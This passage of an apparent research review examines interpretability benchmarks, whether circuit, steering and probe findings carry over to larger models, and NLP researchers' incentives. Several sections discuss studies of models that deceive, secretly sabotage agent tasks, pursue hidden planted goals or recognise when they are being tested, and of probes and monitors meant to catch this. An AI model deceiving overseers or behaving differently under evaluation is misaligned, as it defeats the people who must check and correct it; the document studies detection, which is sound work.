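NLP venues do not seem to be the main source of the field's narrow tasks. All five researchers who introduced the best-known task, indirect object identification, were affiliated with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and their paper went to a machine learning conference. Gupta and colleagues developed InterpBench in a training programme for alignment researchers, with money from safety funders. MIB and SAEBench appeared at ICML, another machine learning conference, and some of MIB's many contributors had grants from Open Philanthropy or from OpenAI's programme on controlling superhuman AI.

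So people who cared a great deal about safety and did not depend on NLP reviewers chose the same short tasks, for much the same reasons. Wang and colleagues hoped that studying one narrow case in detail would reveal things that hold more widely, as studies of a single species do in biology, and they named larger models as the next challenge. The next section covers experiments on how far their findings carry over.

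NLP venues may still have kept the tasks in use longer than they deserved. The low turnout for the shared task suggests that a leaderboard alone does fairly little to attract this community. BlackboxNLP offers stronger evidence of a venue problem. In 2026 its organisers launched a reproducibility challenge, inviting researchers to re-test published findings against stronger or trivial baselines and on other models. They explained that such valuable checks "often lack an appropriate venue". If so, a student gains more from proposing a new method than from discovering that an old one fails, which would slow corrections like the one AxBench supplied.

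The opening section suggested another way to test benchmark culture: see whether a good new benchmark draws researchers to a safety question. AuditBench came out in February 2026, and nobody seems to have counted the papers that use it. Researchers working mainly with Anthropic created it, which also shows that well-resourced groups can take on a different kind of task. If NLP researchers start using its smaller models over the next year or two, that will suggest the lack of a convenient test was an important part of the original problem.

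### Safety questions without an accepted benchmark

Some questions still have no agreed test, and lying shows why. To label an answer as a lie, a researcher has to know that it is false, that the model "knew" it was false and that the model gave it in order to mislead. In one setting of the Liars' Bench dataset, described in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), researchers instruct a model to deceive and ask it about a factual statement. They count a wrong answer as a lie only if the model otherwise judges that statement correctly. This rules out mistakes, but it doesn't show whether the model meant to mislead or was only following the instruction.

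A probe trained on examples of lying may learn to detect something else. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), some deception probes often flag fiction and role-play, so they may be detecting imaginative writing more than an intention to mislead. Testing a probe on kinds of lies that weren't in its training data helps reveal this. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute* includes three such tests, though only one of its four models has data for all of them. *Did you lie?* (2026) evaluates lie detectors on planted models whose beliefs have been verified.

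No accepted benchmark covers lies that a capable model tells for its own purposes. Building one would require a collection of confirmed cases, and confirming a case requires either outside evidence of the model's purpose or a lie detector that already works. Building a benchmark for hidden goals that arise in ordinary training poses the same difficulty. AuditBench can show whether an auditor finds the behaviour that someone planted, but any other behaviour the auditor reports may be a false alarm or a real quirk of the original model.

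Estimates of very rare behaviour are hard to benchmark because the benchmark needs the true rate, and measuring it takes an enormous number of samples. A researcher could instead plant a failure with a trigger of known frequency, but would then have to show that natural failures have similar causes inside the model.

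## Experiments on whether findings carry over to larger models and safety tasks

If findings from small models also hold in large ones, safety research loses very little when the literature relies on small models. A student can work out a mechanism with little compute, and someone with more hardware can confirm it in a larger model. But if the findings change with size, years of careful work may reveal little about the models that could do serious harm.

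A finding can also carry over in part. The two imagined students found six heads that make a one-billion-parameter model agree with mistaken users. Their method may work equally well on a model a hundred times as large. That model may have heads of the same type, but they may be in different places and interact with different components. Even if the circuit looks similar, switching it off may not stop the model from agreeing with mistaken users. The students' paper could therefore be right about the method but wrong about the safety conclusion. Trott proposes separating such aspects of a mechanistic claim, because some may hold in a new model when others do not.

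### Multiple-choice questions in a 70-billion-parameter model

In an early test of scale, *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) examined how Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. The researchers worked at the company and had access to the model's internals. Smaller versions could not do the task. On MMLU, the 70-billion-parameter model chose the right letter 68% of the time, the seven-billion version 26% and the one-billion version 25%, which is the rate for guessing. The seven-billion model reached 32% when the researchers scored the text of the answers instead, so it had some of the knowledge but could not match it to a letter.

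Patching and related methods worked on the large model without major changes. Out of more than 5,000 attention heads and other components, the researchers picked 45 that directly affected the answer. When they copied the activations of these 45 from one question into a run on another, the model mostly gave the answer letter from the first question.

Explaining what the heads computed was harder. The most interesting ones seemed to look for "the Nth item in a list". To test this, the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters such as O, E, B and P. Their simplified account of the heads then recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance, so the heads must also depend on the familiar labels.

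This is good evidence that the methods scale, and nobody could have studied this skill in the smaller versions. But Lieberum and colleagues suspected that the smaller models failed because multiple-choice questions were rare in their training data, not because the task was inherently hard. Researchers now study multiple-choice circuits in models with about a billion parameters, so someone who cannot find a behaviour in a small model may need a newer model rather than a bigger one.

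### The same algorithm in different heads

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) compared circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points during training. All the Pythia models share the same training data. The four tasks were indirect object identification, matching a pronoun to a name's gender, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

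Every model that learned indirect object identification used much the same algorithm. Some heads copied the right name and others suppressed the repeated one, and these two types together explained more than 70% of performance. The type of component carried over better than its role, since suppression heads had worked against the right answer in GPT-2 small but helped in the Pythia models.

Even within one model, individual heads changed roles. In the 160-million-parameter version, a head that copied names stopped doing so after about 30 billion tokens of training, and other heads took over. Larger models also tended to have circuits with more components, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task, but each correlation is based on only a few models.

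Tigges and colleagues concluded that small models can be informative about larger ones. They also warned that they had chosen tasks easy enough for the smallest models, and that harder tasks might allow a wider range of solutions. This warning matters for safety because there may be many more ways to mislead someone than to copy a name.

Later experiments suggest that some differences between published circuits are accidental. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) ran the same circuit search three times on separate samples of prompts. Of the connections specific to one kind of prompt, 87% to 89% appeared in only one run. The connections common to all five kinds of prompt were far more stable. Across five models, a circuit made only of these shared connections gave the right answer 72% to 107% of the probability that the full circuit did. However, the proportion of shared connections that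 appeared in every run fell from 82% in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model to 60% in the 410-million-parameter one.

Larger changes to the prompts can make a circuit fail entirely. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a circuit found on one variant of a task was faithful to another variant in fewer than half of the pairs tested, all within the same model. A list of attention heads from a small model is therefore a poor guide to a large one, since it may not even apply to a reworded version of the original task.

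*What, Where, and How* (2026) compares two code-writing models and reports that they developed circuits for the same programming concepts but processed those concepts at different depths. This suggests the same conclusion, though the paper did not test scale.

### Predicting a larger model's circuit

Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tried to make practical use of this partial similarity in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*. They scored how much each component of a small model mattered for a task, then trained a matrix to convert those scores into scores for a larger model's components. During training, they ran the larger model with its low-scoring components corrupted and adjusted the matrix until the model behaved normally.

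The table gives their results for multiple-choice questions with the best version of their method for each pair of models. The scores are the faithfulness measure from the previous section, averaged over circuits of different sizes. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows how far the method's score lies along the range from a random conversion to a direct search of the larger model.

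| Small model → larger model | Random conversion | Trained conversion | Direct search | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B → 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 | all of it |
| Llama 3, 1B → 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 34% |
| Llama 3, 3B → 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 27% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B → 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 6% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B → 3B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B → 3B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 6% |

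Shao and colleagues report higher percentages, such as 50% for the second row and 28% for the fourth, because they divide the trained score by the direct one. A random conversion would score about 25% on that scale. The success in the first row is also partly due to a weak baseline, since direct search did badly on the three-billion-parameter model.

A small model's circuit can help find a larger model's circuit, but the benefit shrinks quickly and depends on the model family. The method also requires running the larger model many times, so a student who cannot load that model cannot use it. Shao and colleagues note that most circuit research still uses models of about eight billion parameters or fewer, and the largest model they targeted had eight billion.

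### A conclusion that changed with size

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, such as a list of words and their opposites. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) proposed that most of it comes from induction heads, which find where the current word last appeared and copy whatever followed it. The paper had strong evidence for small models made only of attention layers, but warned that the claim was harder to establish for larger models.

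Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with a competing explanation, function vector heads, whose activations summarise the task. They switched off each type in 12 models with 70 million to seven billion parameters and measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten worked examples in every prompt. Some heads function partly as both types, so when the researchers removed one type, they kept the strongest heads of the other.

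In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, induction heads and function vector heads mattered about equally. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads did hardly more damage than removing heads at random, while removing function vector heads still did severe damage. Someone who had studied only the smallest model would have greatly overestimated how much induction heads matter in larger ones.

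Yin and Steinhardt, however, attribute the disagreement more to the choice of measure than to model size. Olsson and colleagues had measured how much better a model predicts the 500th word piece of a text than the 50th, which is a different ability from learning a task from examples. On that measure, induction heads still mattered more in most of the larger models. Using a bigger model would therefore not have been enough to make the original conclusion hold.

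All 12 models fit on a single good graphics card, so limited hardware is a weak excuse for testing this kind of claim on only one model size.

### Old designs as well as small ones

GPT-2 and Pythia are old as well as small, so findings about them may fail to carry over because newer models are designed differently. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared three Pythia models with three Qwen 2.5 models, all between 160 million and seven billion parameters. Each attention head in Pythia has its own weights for reading earlier words, while groups of heads in Qwen share some of those weights. Many current models use the shared design because it saves memory.

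Venkatesh counted how many attention heads he had to remove to cut a model's performance by 80%. On indirect object identification, he had to remove two to five in the Pythia models and one in each Qwen model. On continuing a repeated sequence, he had to remove 22 and 28 in the two larger Pythia models and two to six in the Qwen models. On both tasks, model size made less difference than model family.

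The two families also differ in their training data and methods, as Venkatesh acknowledges, so the shared weights may not be the cause. In the two larger Qwen models, the crucial head for identifying names was in the first layer. Removing a head there might damage the model's basic processing of the prompt, in which case the experiment found a fragile part rather than a compact circuit. Venkatesh tested no safety-relevant behaviour and leaves open whether circuits for deception would look similar.

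### From familiar tasks to harmful intent

The experiments described so far moved from small models to larger ones but kept the tasks simple. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead kept to one model, the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would help detect that a user intends harm, a task that a safety team might want done.

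They thought SAEs could plausibly help here. An ordinary linear probe can use every number in the activations, so it may fit accidental patterns in its training data. A probe limited to a few SAE features should have to rely on broad concepts such as danger or violence, so it might work better on unfamiliar prompts.

The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench with harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. To make the task harder, the researchers added jailbreaks, text meant to get a model to comply with a forbidden request. They also made some harmless prompts look harmful, for example by asking for a count of the words in a dangerous question. This gave 4,046 examples for training and 1,014 for a first test.

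The important test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, including harmless requests that models often refuse by mistake. It also included two jailbreaks and two harmless ways of disguising a prompt, such as asking the model to repeat it in capital letters. None of these four techniques appeared in the probes' training data.

The researchers measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one. A perfect probe scores 1, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the familiar data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts.

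No SAE method matched it. A probe that used the single best feature could not fit the training data properly. A probe with about 20 features did almost perfectly on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed about half the gap.

Part of the problem was that the SAEs lost information. The researchers trained another linear probe on activations reconstructed by an SAE. Using these activations lowered the probe's score by at most 0.0024 on familiar test data, but on unfamiliar prompts it lowered the score by 0.048 with the original SAEs and 0.039 with the improved ones. A developer who tested only on familiar data would have missed almost all of this loss.

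SAEs helped the researchers find flaws in the training data before the comparison with the linear probe. One SAE feature separated the two training sets well because it responded to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers removed this and other superficial differences, which probably helped the linear probe too. The comparison may therefore understate what SAEs can contribute, although other researchers working in parallel found such differences with simpler tools.

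Smith and colleagues could not tell whether their SAEs were badly trained or whether "harmful intent" is not made up of a few neat concepts inside the model. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, argued in the discussion of the results that even a perfect SAE might not have performed best. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few understandable concepts, and that there had never been a strong reason to expect this. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied that harmful intent is a task people care about, and that a gap this large suggests the SAEs had not found the right concepts. He would have been content with a slightly worse result.

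Marks's objection is a fair defence of using SAEs to discover unexpected things, which the experiment did not try to measure. It gives less support to the hope that a method with good scores on its own benchmarks would be useful for monitoring. AxBench had already weakened that hope. The experiment contributed to DeepMind's decision to put less effort into basic SAE research.

The probe's near-perfect score of 0.999 is weak evidence that a probe could catch a model that is itself being deceptive. Harmful intent is a property of what the user wrote, and the model has no incentive to conceal it. Marks also pointed out that someone who uses a probe only to sort prompts learns nothing about how the model works. The researchers did not repeat the test on a larger model.

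### Steering refusals in larger models

Steering has had more testing at 70 billion parameters, with conflicting results. In *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025) used steering to try to make models with seven, 13 and 70 billion parameters refuse dangerous requests more or less often. They found a weaker effect in the larger models and fitted a curve to the decline. But a curve with three adjustable numbers can pass through almost any three points, so it is no basis for predicting the effect in a bigger model.

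*Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) compared newer Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and found the same peak effect in both. Increasing the steering strength helped up to about 2 in the smaller model and about 6 in the larger one, where strong steering also did less damage to the text. Ali and colleagues may therefore have seen a decline partly because they did not steer the largest model strongly enough, though the two projects also used different models and behaviours.

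So the method seems to carry over, but its settings do not. *Patterns and Mechanisms* also reports that steering worked reliably only on the kind of data used to build it. For safety, that may be a bigger limitation than model size, because a dangerous request can take a form nobody anticipated.

### Signs of deception

Experiments on deception show that a negative result from a very small model can mislead. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate deceptive arguments from honest ones in Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. At 1.5 billion, the probes did no better than chance. Above 7 billion, they were right 70% to 80% of the time, and more than 90% of the time in versions trained to reason at length. A student with only the smallest model could have wrongly concluded that probes cannot detect deception.

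The internal signal of deception also became more complicated in larger models. Boxo and colleagues found a direction in the activations that revealed deception, removed it, and looked for another. They could do this about 20 times in a 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 times in 7- and 14-billion-parameter models. Larger models have longer lists of activations, which leaves more room for such directions, but the result is still evidence against the hope that one "lie direction" found in a small model would be enough.

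Deceiving someone over many steps requires a plan, and small models are poor at planning. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that the models of the time could carry out complex deception only by writing out long chains of reasoning, in which they reliably stated their intentions. A monitor could detect the deception by reading that reasoning. A probe that worked on such models might be detecting the stated plan, and could fail on a later model that does not need to write its plan down.

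*Telling FIBS* (2026) addresses this by training probes on a much more varied collection of falsehoods and testing them on very different material, including long records of AI agents secretly sabotaging their work and responses from models that lied about a hidden goal. An earlier attempt to use probes on hidden goals had failed. *Telling FIBS* reports that its probes detected sabotage and deception that the models had not put into words. This is the best evidence so far that the method carries over from short false statements to behavior a safety team would worry about. It is less clear whether probes beat monitors that only read a model's text, because direct comparisons have had mixed results.

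### Signs that a model recognises a test

A model that can tell when it is being tested could behave well only during tests. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, reported that this ability grows smoothly with model size. They built probes from 203 pairs of prompts and applied them to 400 new ones in 15 models, from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. The best probe for each model separated test prompts from ordinary ones more clearly in larger models, and the improvement roughly followed a power law.

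If the trend held, researchers could measure a few small models and forecast the rest. But Chaudhary and colleagues left the Qwen models out of the main analysis, partly because they suspected those models had been trained on test data. The Qwen models also did not follow the trend, and neither did the largest Gemma 3 model. Three of the four remaining families had at most two sizes each, and taking the best layer in each model favors models with more layers.

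In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) repeated the test with more model sizes per family. The table shows the results for Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2. Depth is the position of the best layer, from 0 at the start of the model to 1 at the end. The last column shows how often the model was right when Manek asked it directly whether a prompt came from a test. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

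| Model | Best probe (AUROC) | Depth of best layer | Model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 | 50.7% |

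Neither model family follows a rising curve, and in Gemma both measures fall as the models get larger. Manek also checked whether the models had memorised the test prompts and found no sign that they had. He could not test the top of the original range because he had no 70-billion-parameter model, but the law fails within two families, so it is not safe to extrapolate.

Manek suggests that larger models may recognise a test at an earlier layer because they represent it more abstractly, but the probes may instead be picking up particular words in the prompt. By his definition of depth, the best probe in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model read the input to the first layer, before the model had combined information from different words, so its signal can only reflect which words the prompt contains.

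In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) found a similar problem in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. She trained a probe in the usual way, on benchmark questions and real users' requests, then had a language model rewrite users' requests in the style of a benchmark, for example as multiple-choice questions. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests. It also missed every conversational prompt taken from a test, so it had learned to detect the format of benchmarks rather than their purpose.

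When she trained the probe on all four combinations of purpose and format, its error rate on the rewritten requests fell to 7.2%. But she tested the new probe on further examples from the same four sources, so it may have learned to recognise those sources. Testing it on a fifth, unrelated source would be a better check.

These flaws affect models of every size, so a researcher using the usual prompts on a frontier model would run into them too. A careful experiment on an eight-billion-parameter model clarified the question more than a broad survey that included models of up to 70 billion parameters.

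### What small models cannot show

The evidence that methods carry over to larger models is fairly strong, so small models are good places to debug them. Patching worked at 70 billion parameters, and steering did too once researchers adjusted its strength. The same types of component also recur across models, at least on simple tasks in models of up to about three billion parameters. Specific circuits mostly do not recur. Conclusions about safety have the weakest support, because no one in these experiments established a safety conclusion in a small model and then confirmed it in a frontier model.

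Some behaviours cannot be studied in small models because small models are not capable of them. A model must be able to carry out a long task competently before it can secretly sabotage that task, and it must keep track of what its overseer believes before it can mislead them over many steps. Researchers can train a smaller model to imitate such behaviour, as with AuditBench's 14-billion-parameter models, but they are then studying an imitation. However, even the two-billion-parameter Gemma model could often recognise a test when asked. Neither Manek's probes nor his direct questions addressed whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

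Newer small models can do things that only much larger ones could do a few years ago, so a student today can study lies and refusals that they couldn't have studied with GPT-2.

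## Citation analysis, surveys and interviews of NLP researchers

An interpretability finding can influence other people's work even if it holds only in the small model studied, because researchers may adopt the method, the vocabulary or the general idea. If colleagues use and cite such findings, a student has a good reason to produce more of them, whatever their value for safety. Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) examined this influence in the most detail in *From Insights to Actions*, to test the common complaint that interpretability research has little effect on how people build NLP systems.

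The study covered interpretability and analysis (IA), a broad category that also includes work on the behaviour and limitations of models. For example, a paper showing that a model misreads negated questions counts as IA even if it doesn't examine the model's internals.

### Growth in the number of papers

ACL and EMNLP together published 90 interpretability and analysis (IA) papers in 2020, when the dedicated track began, and 160 in 2023. This 78% growth was the highest of any track that existed in both years. Some of it may be due to Mosbach and colleagues counting a new EMNLP 2023 track, "Language Modeling and Analysis of Language Models", as IA.

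Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out a model's internal algorithms, started from a much lower base. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that a search of the academic database Scopus found the term in 3 publications from 2022, 9 from 2023 and 23 from 2024. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts 100 papers on the subject at three venues in 2025, after 3.7-fold growth, and suggests there could be 300 to 500 a year by 2027. These counts come from different sources, so they can't be read as a single trend. Keyword searches also miss papers about circuits or probes that never use the term.

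Like the acceptance rates at ACL 2023, this growth is evidence that there is no general prejudice against interpretability, but it doesn't show how many of the new papers address a safety-relevant question.

### Building the citation graph

Mosbach and colleagues started with 9,248 papers published at ACL and EMNLP from 2018 to 2023, including 477 on interpretability and analysis (IA). They used Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, to collect every work that these papers cited or that cited them. The resulting graph has 185,384 papers linked by 786,376 citations.

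The researchers took the starting papers' tracks from conference records. For the other papers, they trained a classifier to predict the track from the title and abstract. It chose among 11 tracks and "other", and its F1 score, which balances missed papers against false alarms, was 0.61 out of 1. Some of its errors are reasonable alternatives, because many papers would suit several tracks. When judged only on whether a paper was IA, it was right about 82 of 105 papers that survey respondents had suggested (78.1%) and 488 of 556 that the researchers had labelled by hand (87.8%).

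The classifier found only 42% of the IA papers, although every paper it labelled as IA was one. The second figure doesn't reflect this weakness because most of the 556 papers belonged to other subfields, and a classifier could score well on those while missing many IA papers.

Mosbach and colleagues regard this error as cautious because it makes IA look smaller than it is. But it also inflates one of their main results. When one IA paper cites another and the classifier puts the citing paper in a different track, the citation looks like influence on another subfield.

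They therefore repeated the analysis using only papers with known tracks. Of 2,283 citations to IA papers, 846 (37.1%) came from other IA papers, so most came from other subfields. IA papers made up 11.2% of references in the large language models track, but only 1.3% in sentiment analysis.

### Citation success and centrality

Average citation counts can mislead because a few famous papers collect most of the citations. Mosbach and colleagues instead used the citation success index, which is the probability that a random paper from group *A* has more citations than a random paper from group *B* published in the same year:

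CSI = *P*(citations of *A* > citations of *B*)

A value of 50% means neither group has an advantage. Suppose three IA papers have 2, 5 and 6 citations, while three translation papers have 1, 4 and 300. The translation papers have a far higher average, but the IA paper has more citations in five of the nine possible pairings, or 56%. For the actual 2023 papers, the index for IA against machine translation was 57.1%. Only the ethics and large language models tracks had an advantage over IA that year.

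A student choosing between interpretability and translation could therefore expect slightly better odds of being cited if they chose interpretability. This modest incentive applies to IA as a whole.

The researchers also calculated betweenness centrality, which measures how often a paper lies on the shortest chain of citations between two others. IA papers had the second-highest median of all tracks, behind papers on large language models, so they seem to connect different parts of NLP unusually well.

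### Praise and complaints from 138 researchers

Mosbach and colleagues also surveyed 138 members of the NLP community between March and June 2024. Although 61% of them did not work on interpretability and analysis (IA), 133 of the 138 considered it important. Among those outside the field, 60% said IA gave them research ideas and 65% said it changed their view of what models can and cannot do. Nine respondents said it had no influence on their work.

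Most survey respondents agreed that NLP would have progressed more slowly over the previous five years without findings from interpretability and analysis (IA) research, but most did not agree that the progress would have been impossible. People who worked on IA, read a lot of it or often used its concepts rated its effect on progress lower than others did. These people may know IA's weaknesses better, or outsiders may read mainly the famous papers. Either way, outsiders' higher ratings are a poor basis for judging the typical IA paper.

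Forty-two people answered an optional question about what was missing from the field. A quarter of them wanted a more unified understanding, and one complained of too much focus on "interesting individual behaviors". The next most common complaints were that the work had little practical use, did not improve models and offered nothing to act on. About four people mentioned the lack of agreement on reliable methods. The few respondents who thought IA unimportant also objected that results did not scale and had little impact on the most capable models. Critics of small-model work make a similar argument.

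Ten people asking for unity is weak evidence of what the field thinks. The 133 favourable answers probably overstate the field's enthusiasm, since people who care about interpretability are more likely to spend 12 minutes on a survey about it. Doctoral students made up 41.3% of respondents, while only five respondents were full professors. Students' views matter for understanding how people choose topics, but the paper does not report their answers separately.

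### Whether the most-cited papers depended on interpretability

To see what influential papers were about, two of the researchers labelled the themes of 585 papers from their titles and abstracts, agreeing on more than 90% of the labels. The sample contained 29 papers that several survey respondents had named as influences, the 50 most-cited IA papers and the 50 most-cited papers from other subfields. The other 456 were non-IA papers that Semantic Scholar had automatically labelled as strongly influenced by one of the ten most-cited IA papers.

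About a third of these 456 papers proposed a new method. For example, some researchers drew on datasets for measuring stereotypes to develop ways to reduce bias, and others improved prompting by building on an analysis of how models use examples. So researchers do use IA findings to develop new methods. But a stereotype dataset doesn't require anyone to look inside a model, so its success is weak evidence about the influence of circuits or probes.

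The published accuracy figures also imply that human annotators judged about 68 of the 506 papers counted as non-IA to be IA. These are too few to overturn the result, but they mean that some of the apparent influence on other subfields was influence within IA.

IA research had less effect on the most-cited papers. Of the 50 most-cited papers outside IA, 28 were not highly influenced by any IA paper. Many of the 50 introduced popular models, methods or datasets, and Mosbach and colleagues conclude that IA findings probably did not drive this work, even when the papers cited them.

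Mosbach later co-wrote *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026), which interprets the same evidence more critically. It describes IA's influence as mainly conceptual, since most citations don't credit IA with changing how people train, design or evaluate models.

### Success as usefulness to NLP

These results concern influence on NLP, not on safety. Mosbach and colleagues explicitly left out other effects, such as changes to regulation or users' trust. Suppose a university group finds a reliable way to detect hidden behaviours, and three companies adopt it for internal testing. If only ten NLP papers cite the method, it will look minor in a citation graph, and far less important than a dataset that hundreds of NLP authors use, even if the dataset has no bearing on dangerous behaviour.

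Mosbach and colleagues had good reason to measure the influence of interpretability and analysis research on NLP, because they were answering critics who said it did not help people build better models. Both they and their critics judged interpretability largely by its usefulness to other NLP researchers. A student who adopts this standard will prefer questions whose answers many of those researchers can use. Few of them need to know whether a model is concealing something, so the student is less likely to study that question.

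The survey provides only limited evidence about safety. Respondents could choose "developing safety mechanisms" as a reason for valuing IA, but four other reasons were more popular: understanding models' capabilities and limitations (90%), explaining models to users (66%), making models more trustworthy (59%) and improving their capabilities (50%). Some respondents who chose the first of these may have had dangerous capabilities in mind. In another question, 72% called IA very important for work on "societal implications, bias, misuse, and beyond", the highest figure for any of the five areas listed. Misuse is a safety concern, but the question combined it with bias, which many more NLP researchers study.

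Some respondents rejected usefulness as a standard and valued IA as science. Curiosity can protect a project from short-term demands, but it gives a researcher no particular reason to study deception rather than grammar.

Orgad and colleagues call interpretability work actionable if it informs a decision outside interpretability, such as whether to retrain a model that behaves dangerously. They argue that conferences accept papers for novel methods without requiring a practical demonstration, and that reviewers may dismiss such demonstrations as mere engineering. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who considered them insufficiently actionable.

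Mosbach and colleagues released their data, so a researcher could label the 477 IA papers by whether they address a safety-relevant question and calculate the citation success index for each group. This would show whether NLP authors cite the safety-relevant papers more than the other IA papers, which the current figures cannot show.

### Beliefs about benchmarks, scale and risk in 2022

A student's choice of topic also depends on what they expect other researchers to value. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked researchers whether they agreed with a series of controversial statements and to estimate what share of their colleagues would agree. This survey, the NLP Community Metasurvey, ran in May and June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The results cover 327 people who had published at least two papers at ACL venues in the previous three years,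 about 5% of those eligible. Nearly a third had worked on interpretability and analysis.

| Statement | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| NLP focuses too much on benchmark performance | 88% | 65% |
| NLP focuses too much on scaling up models | 72% | 58% |
| Scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| Most recent research on building explainable models is on the wrong track | 50% | 36% |

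The paper's introduction warns that a junior researcher might avoid an important topic because they wrongly believe that the community does not value it and reviewers would reject it. The table shows that researchers did misjudge one another. They underestimated how many colleagues were tired of benchmarks, though they still expected most to be critical. A belief that everyone else loved benchmarks therefore cannot explain why people kept chasing scores. Reviewers who dislike chasing scores in general may still find a better score the easiest kind of evidence to judge.

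The answers on risk don't suggest that NLP researchers dismissed safety. In 2022, 58% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey left undefined, should be a significant priority for NLP researchers. 36% found it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, and some who disagreed said they would have accepted milder wording. Respondents also predicted the split on AGI fairly accurately, so the typical researcher did not greatly overestimate colleagues' hostility to the subject.

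Even so, a student might have worried about the minority. If three reviewers were drawn at random from a population with these views, there would be about an 80% chance (1 − 0.58³) that at least one did not consider AGI a priority. Such a reviewer might still judge a paper on deception fairly, but the survey did not test that.

Half of the respondents thought that most recent work on explainable models was on the wrong track, a more negative view than Mosbach and colleagues found two years later. The questions differ too much to show that opinions changed, because people can consider a subject important and still think that most of the work on it is misguided. The earlier sample was also skewed towards Americans, who made up 58% of respondents but about 35% of ACL members, and probably towards Twitter users.

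### Interviews about careers and paradigm shifts

Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 NLP researchers between November 2022 and May 2023 for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*. Many described a cycle that begins when someone introduces a powerful new method. Others rush to apply it to every available task, in what the paper calls the exploit phase. When the easy results run out, researchers start to explore the method's flaws, and interpretability becomes more prominent.

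If this account is right, interpretability researchers tend to study a model after others have finished the initial work on it. This delay could help explain why papers on BERT and GPT-2 kept appearing after stronger models existed, even if no reviewer asked for them.

The interviewees thought that applying an established method had low status but a high chance of success. Some had done such work early in their careers in case their riskier, longer projects failed. One said that researchers who try to break with the current paradigm can expect bad reviews, "and that's fatal these days". Several felt that reviewers accept a better benchmark score as a contribution in itself, while other results need more justification.

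This is the closest NLP researchers come to describing the pressure that critics blame for narrow interpretability work. But few interviewees objected to peer review in principle. More often, they blamed the field's rapid growth, inexperienced reviewers and the pressure on junior researchers to publish quickly. The interviews covered NLP in general, so they don't show how often such pressure affects safety projects.

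The choice of interviewees could have biased the findings in either direction. All had at least three publications, so the sample excludes people who left the field after bad reviews. But the researchers found some participants through recommendations from others, so the sample may have included people with similar complaints. Most worked at North American institutions.

Interviewees also described influences outside conferences. Some traced benchmark culture partly to DARPA, the US defence research agency. It once provided "patient money" without demanding specific results, but in the early 2000s it began to require yearly measurements of progress. Others pointed to software, since researchers tend to choose models and methods that popular tools make easy to use. Gururaja and colleagues call this a software lottery. By 2021, 46.7% of papers in the ACL Anthology, the online archive of NLP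 research, cited the language model BERT.

### NLP authors moving to machine learning conferences

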